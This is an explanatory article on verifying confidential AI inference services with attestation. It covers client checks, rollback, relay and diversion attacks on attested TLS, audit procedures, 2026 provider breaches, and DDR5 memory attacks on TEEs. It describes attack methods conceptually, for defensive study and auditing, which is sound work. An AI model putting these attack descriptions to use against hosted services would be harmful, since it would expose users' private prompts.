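Suppose the client sends the nonce 5b07 and the VM's public key is e3f8. In the second run, the host starts the same image with `mitigations=off` on the kernel command line, which changes the launch measurement to e59a. All values are invented.

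| Check | Version 7 as released | With `mitigations=off` |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, from a genuine AMD chip | Valid, from a genuine AMD chip |
| Debugging | Off | Off |
| Firmware level, minimum 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Launch measurement | 7be3, an accepted value | e59a, not an accepted value, so the client stops |
| Log and provenance | Entry for 7be3, commit 4f2a | Not reached |
| GPU evidence | Valid, with accepted firmware | Not reached |
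| Report data | H(e3f8 \|\| 5b07) = 8d21, as in the report | Not reached |
| Prompt | The client encrypts and sends it | The client sends nothing |

In the second run, the processor signed an accurate report about a machine the client should refuse. A client that stopped after checking the signature would have sent the prompt.

Other changes fail at other steps. If the host starts version 7 correctly but allows debugging, the measurement is still 7be3 and only step 3 detects this. If the host forwards the honest VM's report but offers its own key, c0aa, every check before step 7 passes. At step 7, the client calculates H(c0aa || 5b07) and gets 17f4, which doesn't match the 8d21 in the report.

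### Where the client gets its reference values

Step 4 is only as good as the list of accepted values. Four arrangements are in use:

| Source of the values | Example | Who could change the answer unseen | How an update reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled into the app | solstone | Anyone who can give one user a different build of the app | Through a new release of the app |
| Public log | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The log's operator, together with enough dishonest witnesses if there are any | The operator adds an entry and the app stays the same |
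| Blockchain contract | dstack | Whoever runs the server through which the reader queries the blockchain | The contract's owner changes the list in a public transaction |
| Verification service | Intel Trust Authority, for Cohere | The service's staff, or an intruder in its systems | The service changes its own list |

Checking against compiled values needs no outside server, so it still works if an attacker blocks the network path to a log, and no other company is told when someone uses the service. jer and extro still plan to add an append-only log outside their control, but have not set a date. They acknowledge that every key that signs their public records is inside one boundary they control.

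Like the operator of a log, the owner of a blockchain contract can approve a harmful image, but the approval is publicly visible. The weak point is how dstack's key service reads the list of approved compose hashes. If the service reads the list through a server run by the host and doesn't verify the blockchain's proofs, the host could return an old list that still includes a withdrawn release.

Delegating the check to a verification service keeps the client simple. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to delegate, both from the RATS architecture. In the *background-check model*, the client forwards the evidence to the service and waits for an answer. In the *passport model*, the VM gets a signed result from the service and presents it to the client. The result must include the hash of the VM's key and a value tied to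 the connection, because otherwise the host could attach a good result for one machine to a session with another. Either way, the client never compares the measurements itself, so a dishonest service could approve a special image for one person and leave no public trace.

With the Cocos AI client, business customers can also supply the expected values themselves in a policy file. The file can set the launch measurement, minimum firmware versions, guest policy flags and even the identity of the chip. A company with its own security team could calculate these values from the operator's published files, but few individual users could.

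For the chat service, a public log combined with a minimum version number compiled into the app seems best, and it adds little work. The log allows frequent releases, and the minimum version stops a host from going back to a very old release.

### Upgrades and rollback

During an upgrade, clients have to accept two images. The operator first gets clients to accept the new measurement, then replaces the servers, and finally gets clients to reject the old measurement. In November 2026, solstone was partway through this process. According to jer and extro, a new image had just gone into service because the old one had two vulnerabilities, one in the kernel and one in the model server's handling of media files. The old image stayed in use while users updated their apps, and even an up-to-date app could connect to either image.

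An overlap like this allows a *rollback attack*. A malicious host starts the old image, exploits the known flaw and reads the prompts. The image is genuine and its measurement is still acceptable, so every check passes.

A transparency log can't prevent this by itself. Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log, so the inclusion proof for image version 6 will remain valid. The operator could add an entry that withdraws version 6, but the host could show the client a signed root from before the withdrawal, so the client has to require a recent root.

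Another solution is a signed list of current releases with a short lifetime. The client would accept a release only if it appeared both in the log and on the current list, so whoever signs the list could remove releases but not add an unlogged one. If the list is valid for seven days, clients can keep accepting a flawed image for up to seven days after it is withdrawn. A one-hour lifetime would protect better against rollback, but an outage at the signing server would soon lock out every user.

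Withdrawal has to cover every value that admits the flawed software. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems published a critical advisory saying that its generated policies didn't detect all image substitutions. A corrected policy has a new hash, but the weak policy remains usable if an operator adds the new hash without removing the old one.

Processor firmware needs the same treatment. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, and the solstone client reads that version from the chip's certificate. The oldest version the client accepts is the one solstone's machines reported when the company approved the image, which may not be AMD's newest. The client also accepts three processor families, although the service uses only one, and it doesn't yet check AMD's revocation list. The company plans to have the service supply a current copy of that list, which is safe because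 AMD signs it and the client can verify the signature.

### When a check can't finish

If the client can't reach the log or the GPU's evidence is missing, a client that *fails open* sends the prompt anyway, perhaps with a warning. Anyone who controls the network can then bypass the check by blocking the log. The solstone client *fails closed*, meaning that if any check fails, it sends nothing and doesn't fall back to another service. Users then lose access during an outage, so an operator should expect pressure to relax the rule. Accepting a saved copy of the log's root for a fixed number of hours is a reasonable compromise.

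A client can also fail open by mistake. In August 2026, Cocos AI published an advisory, rated 9.1 out of 10, saying that its client could accept SEV-SNP evidence with empty or missing report data. Such a report can be genuine, but it isn't tied to any key. Miladinovic and colleagues had earlier identified a related danger in their own client, which replaces the programming language's standard certificate check with its own because the certificates are usually self-signed. A bug in that replacement could leave the connection completely unverified.

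Testing with honest servers won't find these bugs. Developers need to give the client expired reports, wrong nonces, empty fields and altered measurements, and confirm that it rejects each one. Miladinovic and colleagues plan such tests.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A client that makes every check can still accept evidence from a machine other than the one it meant to reach. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden described two attacks that cause this. Both affect *attested TLS*, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

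#### Diversion

In a *diversion attack*, an attacker redirects the client to another machine running the same software. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, trace the problem to protocols that omit the certificate a normal TLS server presents for its name. Two of the protocols they studied, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal called TLS-a, use attestation evidence instead, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

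The attacker must control the client's network connection and have compromised one TEE, anywhere, that runs the accepted software. For the chat service, that could be a server in the attacker's laboratory. Publishing image version 7 makes this easier, because anyone with a suitable AMD machine, firmware and configuration can then produce a genuine report containing 7be3. The client needs some evidence of where the machine is or who owns it, but this doesn't mean the operator should keep the image secret.

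Checking an ordinary certificate for the service's name alongside the attestation report stops outsiders from posing as the service. But the operator holds the certificate and could still run version 7 on a machine that its staff can physically attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proof that a machine belongs to a particular organization. It argues that diversion matters only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, so proof of ownership by a trustworthy organization would be enough. The client still has to decide which organizations to trust, which is a problem if it suspects the cloud provider. jer and extro list among their own gaps that nothing in solstone's evidence shows that a machine belongs to the company, or where it is.

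#### Relay

In a *relay attack*, the client's connection ends at the attacker, who presents evidence from a genuine VM elsewhere. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) uses ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to a connection. In all seven, the server sends its evidence during the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

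| What report data contains | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| The random value in the client's first TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| A separate attestation nonce | None named |
| A value derived early in the handshake | None named |
| The server's public key | None named |
| The nonce and the early value | None named |
| The nonce and the public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, and Meta's updated specification |
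| The nonce, the public key and the early value | An earlier IETF draft |

All seven failed, including the chat service's combination of nonce and public key. If the evidence contains only a random value from the client, the attacker can pass that value to a genuine VM and return the VM's report. If the evidence includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE.

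NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in Cocos AI, lists physical access, side channels and flaws in how processors execute instructions ahead of time as ways to get the key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds weak key generation. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random numbers while signaling success. A processor will still sign a report containing the hash of a predictable key. The operator can also put the key at risk by generating it outside the VM and delivering it later, since a copy then exists elsewhere.

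#### How serious is it?

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) argues that attestation in these products adds little security and gives users a false sense of security. That seems too strong. When the evidence includes the public key, a host that hasn't stolen the private key still can't read the traffic, and stopping that host is the main reason for using a TEE. The criticism applies better to evidence that contains only a random value.

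Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. CVE-2026-33697 scored 7.5 out of 10, while several known hardware attacks on TEEs scored between 2.5 and 5.9. But an attacker may first need one of those hardware attacks to steal the key, so the scores don't show that the protocol is easier to attack.

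The finding still matters because an attacker who briefly reads one VM's memory could steal its key and impersonate that VM for as long as it uses the key. Creating a new key for each connection, as Cocos AI does, limits the damage.

#### How vendors replied

Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding. They wrote that Cocos AI is secure as long as the private key stays in the TEE, but that a good design shouldn't depend on that one assumption. NVD lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and recorded no patch when it published the entry in March 2026. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic later announced a redesign that ties the evidence to the session.

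In July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks on Contrast. Privasys, which makes software for TEEs, published several in September and moved two of its TLS libraries to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July. Meta changed its specification, but in September Sardar and colleagues still considered both Meta's design and Contrast vulnerable.

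Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in one way of connecting attestation to a network session rather than in the hardware. This is a fair description of the relay attack. Van Lare recommends that machines pass attestation before receiving secrets. Anjuna, where Van Lare is an executive, sells confidential computing software that already does this. The approach works for an operator who controls the secrets, but if one of them is the server's private key, a user has to trust whoever delivers it.

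#### Fixes at the IETF

The remedy for relay attacks is to include in the evidence something that differs between the attacker's two connections. In TLS, the client and server each contribute to a shared secret, so an attacker in the middle has one secret with the client and another with the VM. If the evidence covers a value derived from the VM's secret, the client calculates a different value from its own secret and rejects the evidence.

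The draft by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues does this after the handshake:

1. The client and server complete a normal TLS handshake, including the usual certificate check.
2. The client requests further authentication over the encrypted connection.
3. The VM sends evidence that includes a value derived from that connection and the hash of an identity key.
4. The client calculates both and compares them with the evidence.

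The certificate check also makes diversion harder for outsiders. The client can repeat steps 2 to 4 during a long session without reconnecting, which attestation during the handshake doesn't allow.

The connection can be used before the attestation evidence arrives. In the meeting notes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. The chat client would have to hold the prompt back itself until then, and a programming error could send it too early.

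A rival draft keeps attestation in the handshake and adds another round afterwards. In September, Sardar and colleagues wrote that the draft's handshake evidence still didn't prevent relay attacks because it included no shared secret. Rescorla, in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, takes no position on the draft's security but objects that it adds a message to TLS and extends how TLS derives its keys, both of which the working group's charter forbids. Neither draft is close to being a standard. According to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, as of autumn 2026 the group had adopted only the document on security goals and use cases.

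The solstone client already has a protection of this kind. After the TLS session is established, the machine signs a second statement over a value that both ends derive from the session. An attacker who had stolen only the machine's TLS key would have a different session with the client, so the machine's statement wouldn't match. The chat service could add the same step between checking report data and sending the prompt. This would stop relay attacks but not diversion, because a diverted client has a valid session with a VM in the wrong place.

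### Why a provider's web page is weak evidence

For users who reach the chat service through a browser, the operator could put the whole procedure in the page's code, which would fetch the report, check it and show a green tick. But the operator also supplies the page, usually afresh on each visit. It could send one user a version that shows the tick without checking anything, or one that checks a genuine VM but sends the prompt somewhere else. If the next visit loaded the normal page, there would be no evidence unless the user had saved the altered one.

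An installed app has a milder form of the same weakness, since its developer can change it through an update. But an app changes less often than a web page, which can load new code on every visit. Users can also keep a copy of the app, and outsiders can compare that copy with the published source if the build is reproducible.

Even a trustworthy page can't tie the attestation report to the browser's own connection, because browsers don't let a page's code read the server's TLS certificate or derive a value from the TLS session. The page instead has to encrypt the prompt to a key in report data before the browser encrypts it again with TLS. If the page is trustworthy, this keeps the prompt from an ordinary front end that decrypts the TLS traffic.

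A separate verification tool from an independent developer provides better evidence that the service runs the published software. However, the tool checks only its own connection, and the operator could route the browser's connection to a different server. To protect the prompt, the same program has to make the checks and encrypt the prompt. This could be an installed client or a small program on the user's computer that forwards requests.

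## Auditing a running service and learning from failures

A client can check that a server runs an approved release, but someone else has to decide which releases to approve. For the chat service, an outside auditor would have to establish that the software identified by 7be3 keeps prompts private. Several services that failed in 2026 had accurate attestation reports, and their clients could have done every check correctly and still exposed their users.

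### The auditor's procedure

An auditor starts with the live machines, works back to the source, and finishes each step with a record that others can check.

| Step | What it should produce | For the chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Collect live reports | A dated archive of the evidence from every machine that handles unencrypted prompts | Reports containing 7be3 and some of the other 23 accepted values |
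| Match measurements to images | The image and settings behind each value, and a list of values nobody can explain | Image version 7, its firmware and 16 CPUs for 7be3 |
| Match images to source | A commit for each component, and a list of components without source | 4f2a for the model server, nothing for the GPU's firmware |
| Rebuild what can be rebuilt | A match, a mismatch or a failed build for each component | 91c0 again, or some other digest |
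| List the inputs the host controls | Each input marked as measured, checked by measured code, or neither | Secret settings, the description of the virtual hardware, message headers |
| Read what the code permits | Each privacy claim, with the evidence for and against it | Who can log in, and what can leave the VM |
| Repeat at each release | A list of changes, and a new verdict | Version 8 compared with version 7 |

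#### From live reports to source

The auditor needs evidence from every machine on the prompt's route. Venice sells private inference that runs on other companies' machines. In August, Juraj Bednar, who develops a program that encrypts requests to Venice, traced their route. He describes a gateway run by Phala that decrypts the prompt and forwards it to a router, which passes it to a GPU server (Juraj, 2026). The gateway's measured code checks the next machine's evidence, which Bednar could also download and verify himself. But nobody had measured the serving software on the GPU server, where the model processes the prompt.

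The auditor should also collect reports at irregular times and through ordinary customer accounts. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry on Andrew Miller's website, rechecks several providers' evidence daily and saves the results. It is a useful archive, but it always runs at 13:17 UTC, so a dishonest provider could prepare for it. The archive should also record which model each report describes. On May 5, 2026, a client that compared the model named in the report with the one it had requested caught NEAR AI substituting a Qwen model for a DeepSeek model. A substitution like that doesn't expose the prompt.

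To match a measurement to an image, the auditor calculates the value from the published files instead of accepting the operator's label. If the chat service returned a report with a value outside the 24 accepted ones, that would be a finding even if the signature were valid. The auditor should also note whether the image is a production or development version. At Venice, Bednar could not match the measurement to an image because the gateway's operating system image was not public.

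Wilde and colleagues could reproduce only ten of 115 deployments, so an auditor's rebuild will often fail to match the running program. After a mismatch, the auditor's reading of the source may not apply to that program. The gateway that Bednar examined compiled its software from a stated commit each time it started, using cached files that the measurement didn't cover. An auditor could read the commit but had no fixed binary to compare with a rebuild.

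#### Inputs from outside the measurement

A confidential VM takes in a lot of data that its launch measurement doesn't cover, and the host or operator can change much of it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives two examples from its review of Meta's system before launch. The VM loaded a configuration file after the processor took the measurement, and a malicious insider could have used it to make the VM run other code. The host also supplied tables describing the VM's virtual hardware, and false tables could have given a fake device access to protected memory. In both cases, the attestation report would have looked normal.

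Meta now accepts only harmless characters in the configuration values and rejects settings known to be dangerous. It also checks signatures on the hardware tables during startup. An input on an auditor's list is acceptable if the measurement covers it or measured code checks it before use, and Meta's fixes correspond to these two cases. The writable disk behind Apple's CVE-2026-20685 would have met neither condition.

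The list should include the cloud's management interface. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an attack on Phala's cloud service that began on May 31. Some of the service's management functions didn't check whether the person changing a VM owned it. An attacker used this to replace the start-up scripts of roughly 100 VMs, and the new scripts sent the VMs' secrets to an outside server. A customer noticed the attack the next day, before Phala's monitoring did.

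Phala writes that the attack didn't affect the TEE hardware or the attestation chain, which is probably true in a narrow sense. The registry describes the start-up script on Phala's machines as measured, so a changed script should have produced a different value in the next report. But the attacker already had the secrets by the time anyone could compare the values. VMs that got their keys from Phala's blockchain-based key service were not affected, because they used a path that the faulty functions couldn't reach. An auditor therefore has to ask who can change each input and whether the VM receives its secrets before or after somebody approves the change.

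#### What the measured code allows

*Auditing a project*, a guide on Miller's website, describes a method for this step that an AI coding agent can use for a first pass. The auditor finds the project's central claim, turns it into statements that a test could disprove, and traces everything that could affect each one. The auditor then runs the same software locally, where they can read the logs, alter stored files and send malformed requests.

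For the chat service, the claim that nobody outside the VM can read a conversation would become at least these statements:

- Nobody can log in to the VM.
- No setting makes the model server save prompts or send them elsewhere.
- Every administrative function requires a password.
- If a check on another machine fails, the VM sends that machine nothing.
- Only the client's own key can decrypt the answer.

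The guide lets the auditor assume that the platform under the project works as documented, or leave it to a separate audit. This keeps each review short, but for confidential inference someone still has to audit the platform. Two of this year's problems were in operating system images and their start-up scripts, which a review of the application alone would not have covered.

Auditors should also test their own tools. The registry uses verification software from Phala that read the results of NVIDIA's and Intel's online checks without verifying the signatures on them, so a tick in the registry's GPU column was weaker evidence than it appeared. Testing the software with a falsely signed result would have revealed the problem.

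#### Repeating the audit

The report should name the exact commit, list what the auditor left out, and state how confident the auditor is in each finding. The guide recommends signing it. The next release needs a new verdict, though the auditor can concentrate on what changed. Unchanged code should also be reviewed again if the software around it has changed, because a function that was safe behind one proxy may not be safe behind another.

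Few services get this much attention. Miller says he knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty program that covers this software. zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack didn't cover the services built on it. Phala lists changes made after a dstack audit, including safer firmware settings and the removal of a terminal program from production images, but hardening production images doesn't help a service that runs a development image.

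Meta's professional audit, by Trail of Bits, was more thorough and reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor. One fix stopped attackers from reusing old attestation reports but did not prevent the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues later described.

### Which links held in 2026

Miller wrote the fullest outside account of the November cases, but he has ties to the projects involved. He develops a hosting tool built on dstack, which underlies NEAR AI's and Phala's services, and he wrote one of the reviews that missed the Venice flaw. The registry and the audit guide are on his website, so they don't independently confirm his article. The companies also published their own reports, but each company has an interest in making its incident look limited.

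| Case | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Phala's models on RedPill, May | The report correctly identified the image | The image let the operator log in |
| Phala's cloud service, June | The hardware, according to Phala | Control over who could change start-up scripts |
| Phala, November | No sign that the hardware failed | The server ran in a mode that bypassed the protection |
| NEAR AI, November | The attested software was public | That software had a flaw that let an attacker in |
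| Venice, November | Encryption of the prompt to an attested key | Control over the key used for the answer |

### An accurate report about an unsafe image

In May 2026, the registry found that Phala's models on RedPill, a service that resells access to several providers, were running on development images that included a remote login service. The start-up script, which the measurement covered, took a login key from the operator and installed it for the administrator account. Anyone with that key could have read prompts inside the VM.

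The evidence from these machines was otherwise good. One model, gpt-oss-20b, passed the registry's checks of the nonce, the processor's report, the key in report data, the GPU and the hash of the configuration. The script was visible in that configuration, so an auditor would have found the problem by reading it, but would have approved the image after confirming only that the hashes matched.

The login key was a secret setting, and dstack's configuration hash leaves out its value, so the report would look the same whether or not the operator had installed a key. The registry concluded that no check by the client could solve this. A client could still refuse every image that permits a login, but it would have had to refuse all the affected models. Phala could have fixed the problem by switching to the production version of the same image, which has no login service and would have required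 no configuration change.

In August, Bednar found a similar weakness in the gateway that Phala ran for Venice. The gateway used a development image with remote login enabled, and its start-up script could install an administrator's key. Neither he nor the registry reported that anyone had used such a login to read prompts.

### A server in bypass mode

A test that didn't involve attestation revealed the November breach at Phala. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent AI providers about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link or login credential, and watched for anyone using them. Each link or credential appeared only in one prompt, so its use showed that somebody had read that prompt.

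Dragos found that attackers had been inside three providers, in one case since mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). None of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag.

OpenRouter routes customers' requests to many inference providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The announcement didn't name the three, but it linked to an incident report from Phala. Miller, citing a social media post, says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Of the three, he describes only Phala as running all its inference in TEEs.

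According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which Phala's customer traffic passed through software left in this mode.

Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. This is plausible if bypass mode changes a measured setting. If it doesn't, the client can't tell a protected server from an unprotected one. An auditor should start the same image with and without bypass mode and compare the attestation reports.

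Customers who reached Phala through OpenRouter were also relying on OpenRouter's choice of providers. OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously and to trace where requests go. It will require assurances before restoring the zero-retention label, but its announcement doesn't mention checking providers' attestation reports. Checking them would be sensible where providers offer them. The breach hurt Phala's business. Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, but Miller found no such traffic after November 11.

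Planted secrets are worth adding to any audit because they test whether prompts stay private, which is what users care about, whatever the attestation report contains. They can't detect a thief who reads prompts without using anything in them.

### A flaw inside the attested software

NEAR AI's case in November is the hardest one for the chain to prevent, because the customer could verify the software and the software was still unsafe. NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, an open-source program that runs inside the TEE. An attacker exploited a flaw in it and ran code on one inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) gives the following account of what was exposed:

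- On November 8, the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those sent in confidential mode.
- The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users of a chat product that NEAR AI had already retired.
- The attacker took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, which were on an older system outside the TEE.
- Two customers' access keys appeared in logs.

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat product. Miller places the intrusion between November 6 and 8, slightly earlier than the exposure NEAR AI describes.

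The link between source and server worked in this case. The code and configuration were public, and NEAR AI doesn't report that anyone had substituted another image. The weakness was in the code itself, which the processor measured along with everything else. In May, the registry had given NEAR AI the higher of its two grades, on the condition that customers used a client that accepted only known releases. That grade depended on public records of each configuration change and did not cover flaws in SGLang.

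In August, Teemoon's volunteers noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password. In September, they added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outsiders away from those functions. They missed that one of the functions could run code and that the proxy could let an outside request through. An auditor who finds an open function should ask what it could do in the worst case and what would happen if the barrier in front of it failed. Setting a password would have been an easy precaution even before anyone knew the answers.

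The incident also shows why clients should keep the attestation reports they receive. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI had not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the affected server, or whether the server handled chats from the Brave browser's assistant, which uses one of NEAR AI's models. With a saved report, a user could at least check whether their session ran on the flawed release.

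NEAR AI has since updated SGLang on all its inference servers, and says it now reviews the software inside the TEE as carefully as the TEE itself. The company could also limit how far an intruder can get. The attacker went from one inference server to the company's other systems, so an audit of the chat service should list what the VM can reach as well as what can reach the VM.

### Four reviews and one missed key

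Venice encrypts prompts on the user's device with a key authenticated by an attestation report, and tells users in its documentation that only the TEE can decrypt them. The TEE encrypts its answer with a second key, which arrives with the request. In the format Venice uses, this key is sent outside the encrypted part of the message, in a field that Venice's server rewrites on every request. An insider at Venice, or someone who had broken into its servers, could therefore have substituted a different key and read the answers.

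The security researcher KTibow reported this weakness in November and said that Venice or Phala could use it to read a user's whole conversation. Miller writes that volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing the weakness. Miller did one of these reviews and Bednar did two.

Besides the login and the unmeasured GPU server, Bednar's careful August review found that when the gateway's check of the next machine failed, the gateway recorded the failure in a receipt and sent the prompt anyway. Venice's interface rejected the option that would have made the gateway stop. Bednar also concluded that Venice itself could not read prompts, but KTibow's finding undermines that conclusion, because an answer often repeats much of the question and the weakness reportedly exposed more than answers.

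Automated checks didn't help either. In the registry's spring results, one of Venice's encrypted models was the only entry to pass every check required of it, but none of the checks verified which key would encrypt the answer.

The four reviews seem to have provided much less assurance than their number suggests. The reviewers all read the code but concentrated on the prompt's path to the model, so a fifth review of the same kind might also have missed the flaw. A reviewer who started from the claim that only the client's key can decrypt the answer would have asked where the TEE gets that key. Any field outside the encryption belongs on the list of inputs the operator controls.

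### When the hardware reports something false

These audits all assume that the processor measures the VM correctly and that nobody else can forge its signature. Someone with physical access to the server may be able to violate either assumption. Confidential VMs encrypt their memory, but chip makers left out some protections so that the encryption could cover a server's large memory without slowing the server too much.

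Researchers exploited this in two attacks on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. In both, they placed a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, describes an attack that reads encrypted memory traffic without altering it. The encryption produces the same result whenever the same data is written to the same address, so patterns in the traffic can reveal secrets. The attack recovered keys that sign attestation reports, which is enough to forge a report even for software that runs outside a TEE.

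The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, a September 2026 attack in which a board installed in the server silently discards some of the processor's writes to memory. The old data left in memory is still validly encrypted, so the processor can't tell that it is out of date. The board costs less than $200 to build, but the attacker also needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install it.

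On Intel TDX, DDRop read another VM's private memory and switched that VM into debug mode, but demonstrated these two results only under TDX's default memory-protection setting. It also overwrote a stored launch measurement so that an attacker's VM could pass as a trusted one. An attacker can therefore obtain a false report without stealing a key, because the genuine processor signs the wrong measurement.

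#### How companies responded

Intel and AMD both treated TEE.fail as outside the attacks their products are meant to stop, and AMD planned no fix. This is consistent with what the industry promises about physical attacks, but it leaves the problem to whoever runs the servers.

Phala responded to a DDR5 attack of this kind with a plan called Proof-of-Cloud, which would verify where each machine is and revoke any that someone has moved or compromised. Phala is working on it with Intel, Secret Network and NEAR AI. Verifying location would help against an attacker who keeps a machine in a private laboratory, which is also the main danger in a diversion attack, but it would do little against a technician in the approved data center. Phala told its users that their workloads remained secure and that they didn't need to do anything, but a location check can't justify that much reassurance.

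After WireTap, a related attack that extracted signing keys from SGX, Phala decided to move from SGX to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. The move avoided that attack, but DDRop shows that TDX is also vulnerable to an attacker who can reach the memory.

Meta's clients trust only individually approved processors, and Meta publishes the identities of its approved machines in external logs. An attacker therefore cannot use a key stolen from a processor outside Meta's fleet against WhatsApp's users. As with Proof-of-Cloud, the remaining risk is an attack on an approved machine.

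#### What survives a forged report

Suppose a technician uses one of these attacks on one of the chat service's servers. The server runs an altered VM that copies every prompt, but its report contains 7be3 and the hash of the altered VM's public key. The client finds a valid signature, an accepted measurement and a matching key. It also finds 7be3 in the log, with provenance that names commit 4f2a, so it encrypts the prompt to the altered VM.

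Reviewers read 4f2a, the build produced 91c0, and the published image has the launch measurement 7be3. The first four links in the chain still describe version 7 correctly, but they no longer show that this server runs it. The signed report fails, and so does the encrypted session, because the client learned the session's key from that report.

The build record remains trustworthy only if it doesn't depend on the same hardware. An attacker who can forge reports could also forge the record of an attested build and make a malicious container appear to come from 4f2a. Reproducible builds and provenance signed by an honest build platform don't have this weakness, so there is good reason to combine an attested build with one of them for important components.

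An attacker who uses an extra circuit board to overwrite a measurement affects only that machine, but a stolen signing key works from anywhere until the chip maker revokes it or clients stop accepting that processor. An auditor can search archived live reports for processors that aren't on the operator's list, and can continue to plant secrets in test prompts. Neither method will reliably detect a single altered server that presents its usual identity and only reads the data passing through it.

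A remote auditor cannot see whether somebody has added a board to a memory slot, so the audit report should name the company that controls physical access to the servers and describe any independent inspection of them. If there has been none, the auditor should list physical tampering among the risks the audit did not cover.
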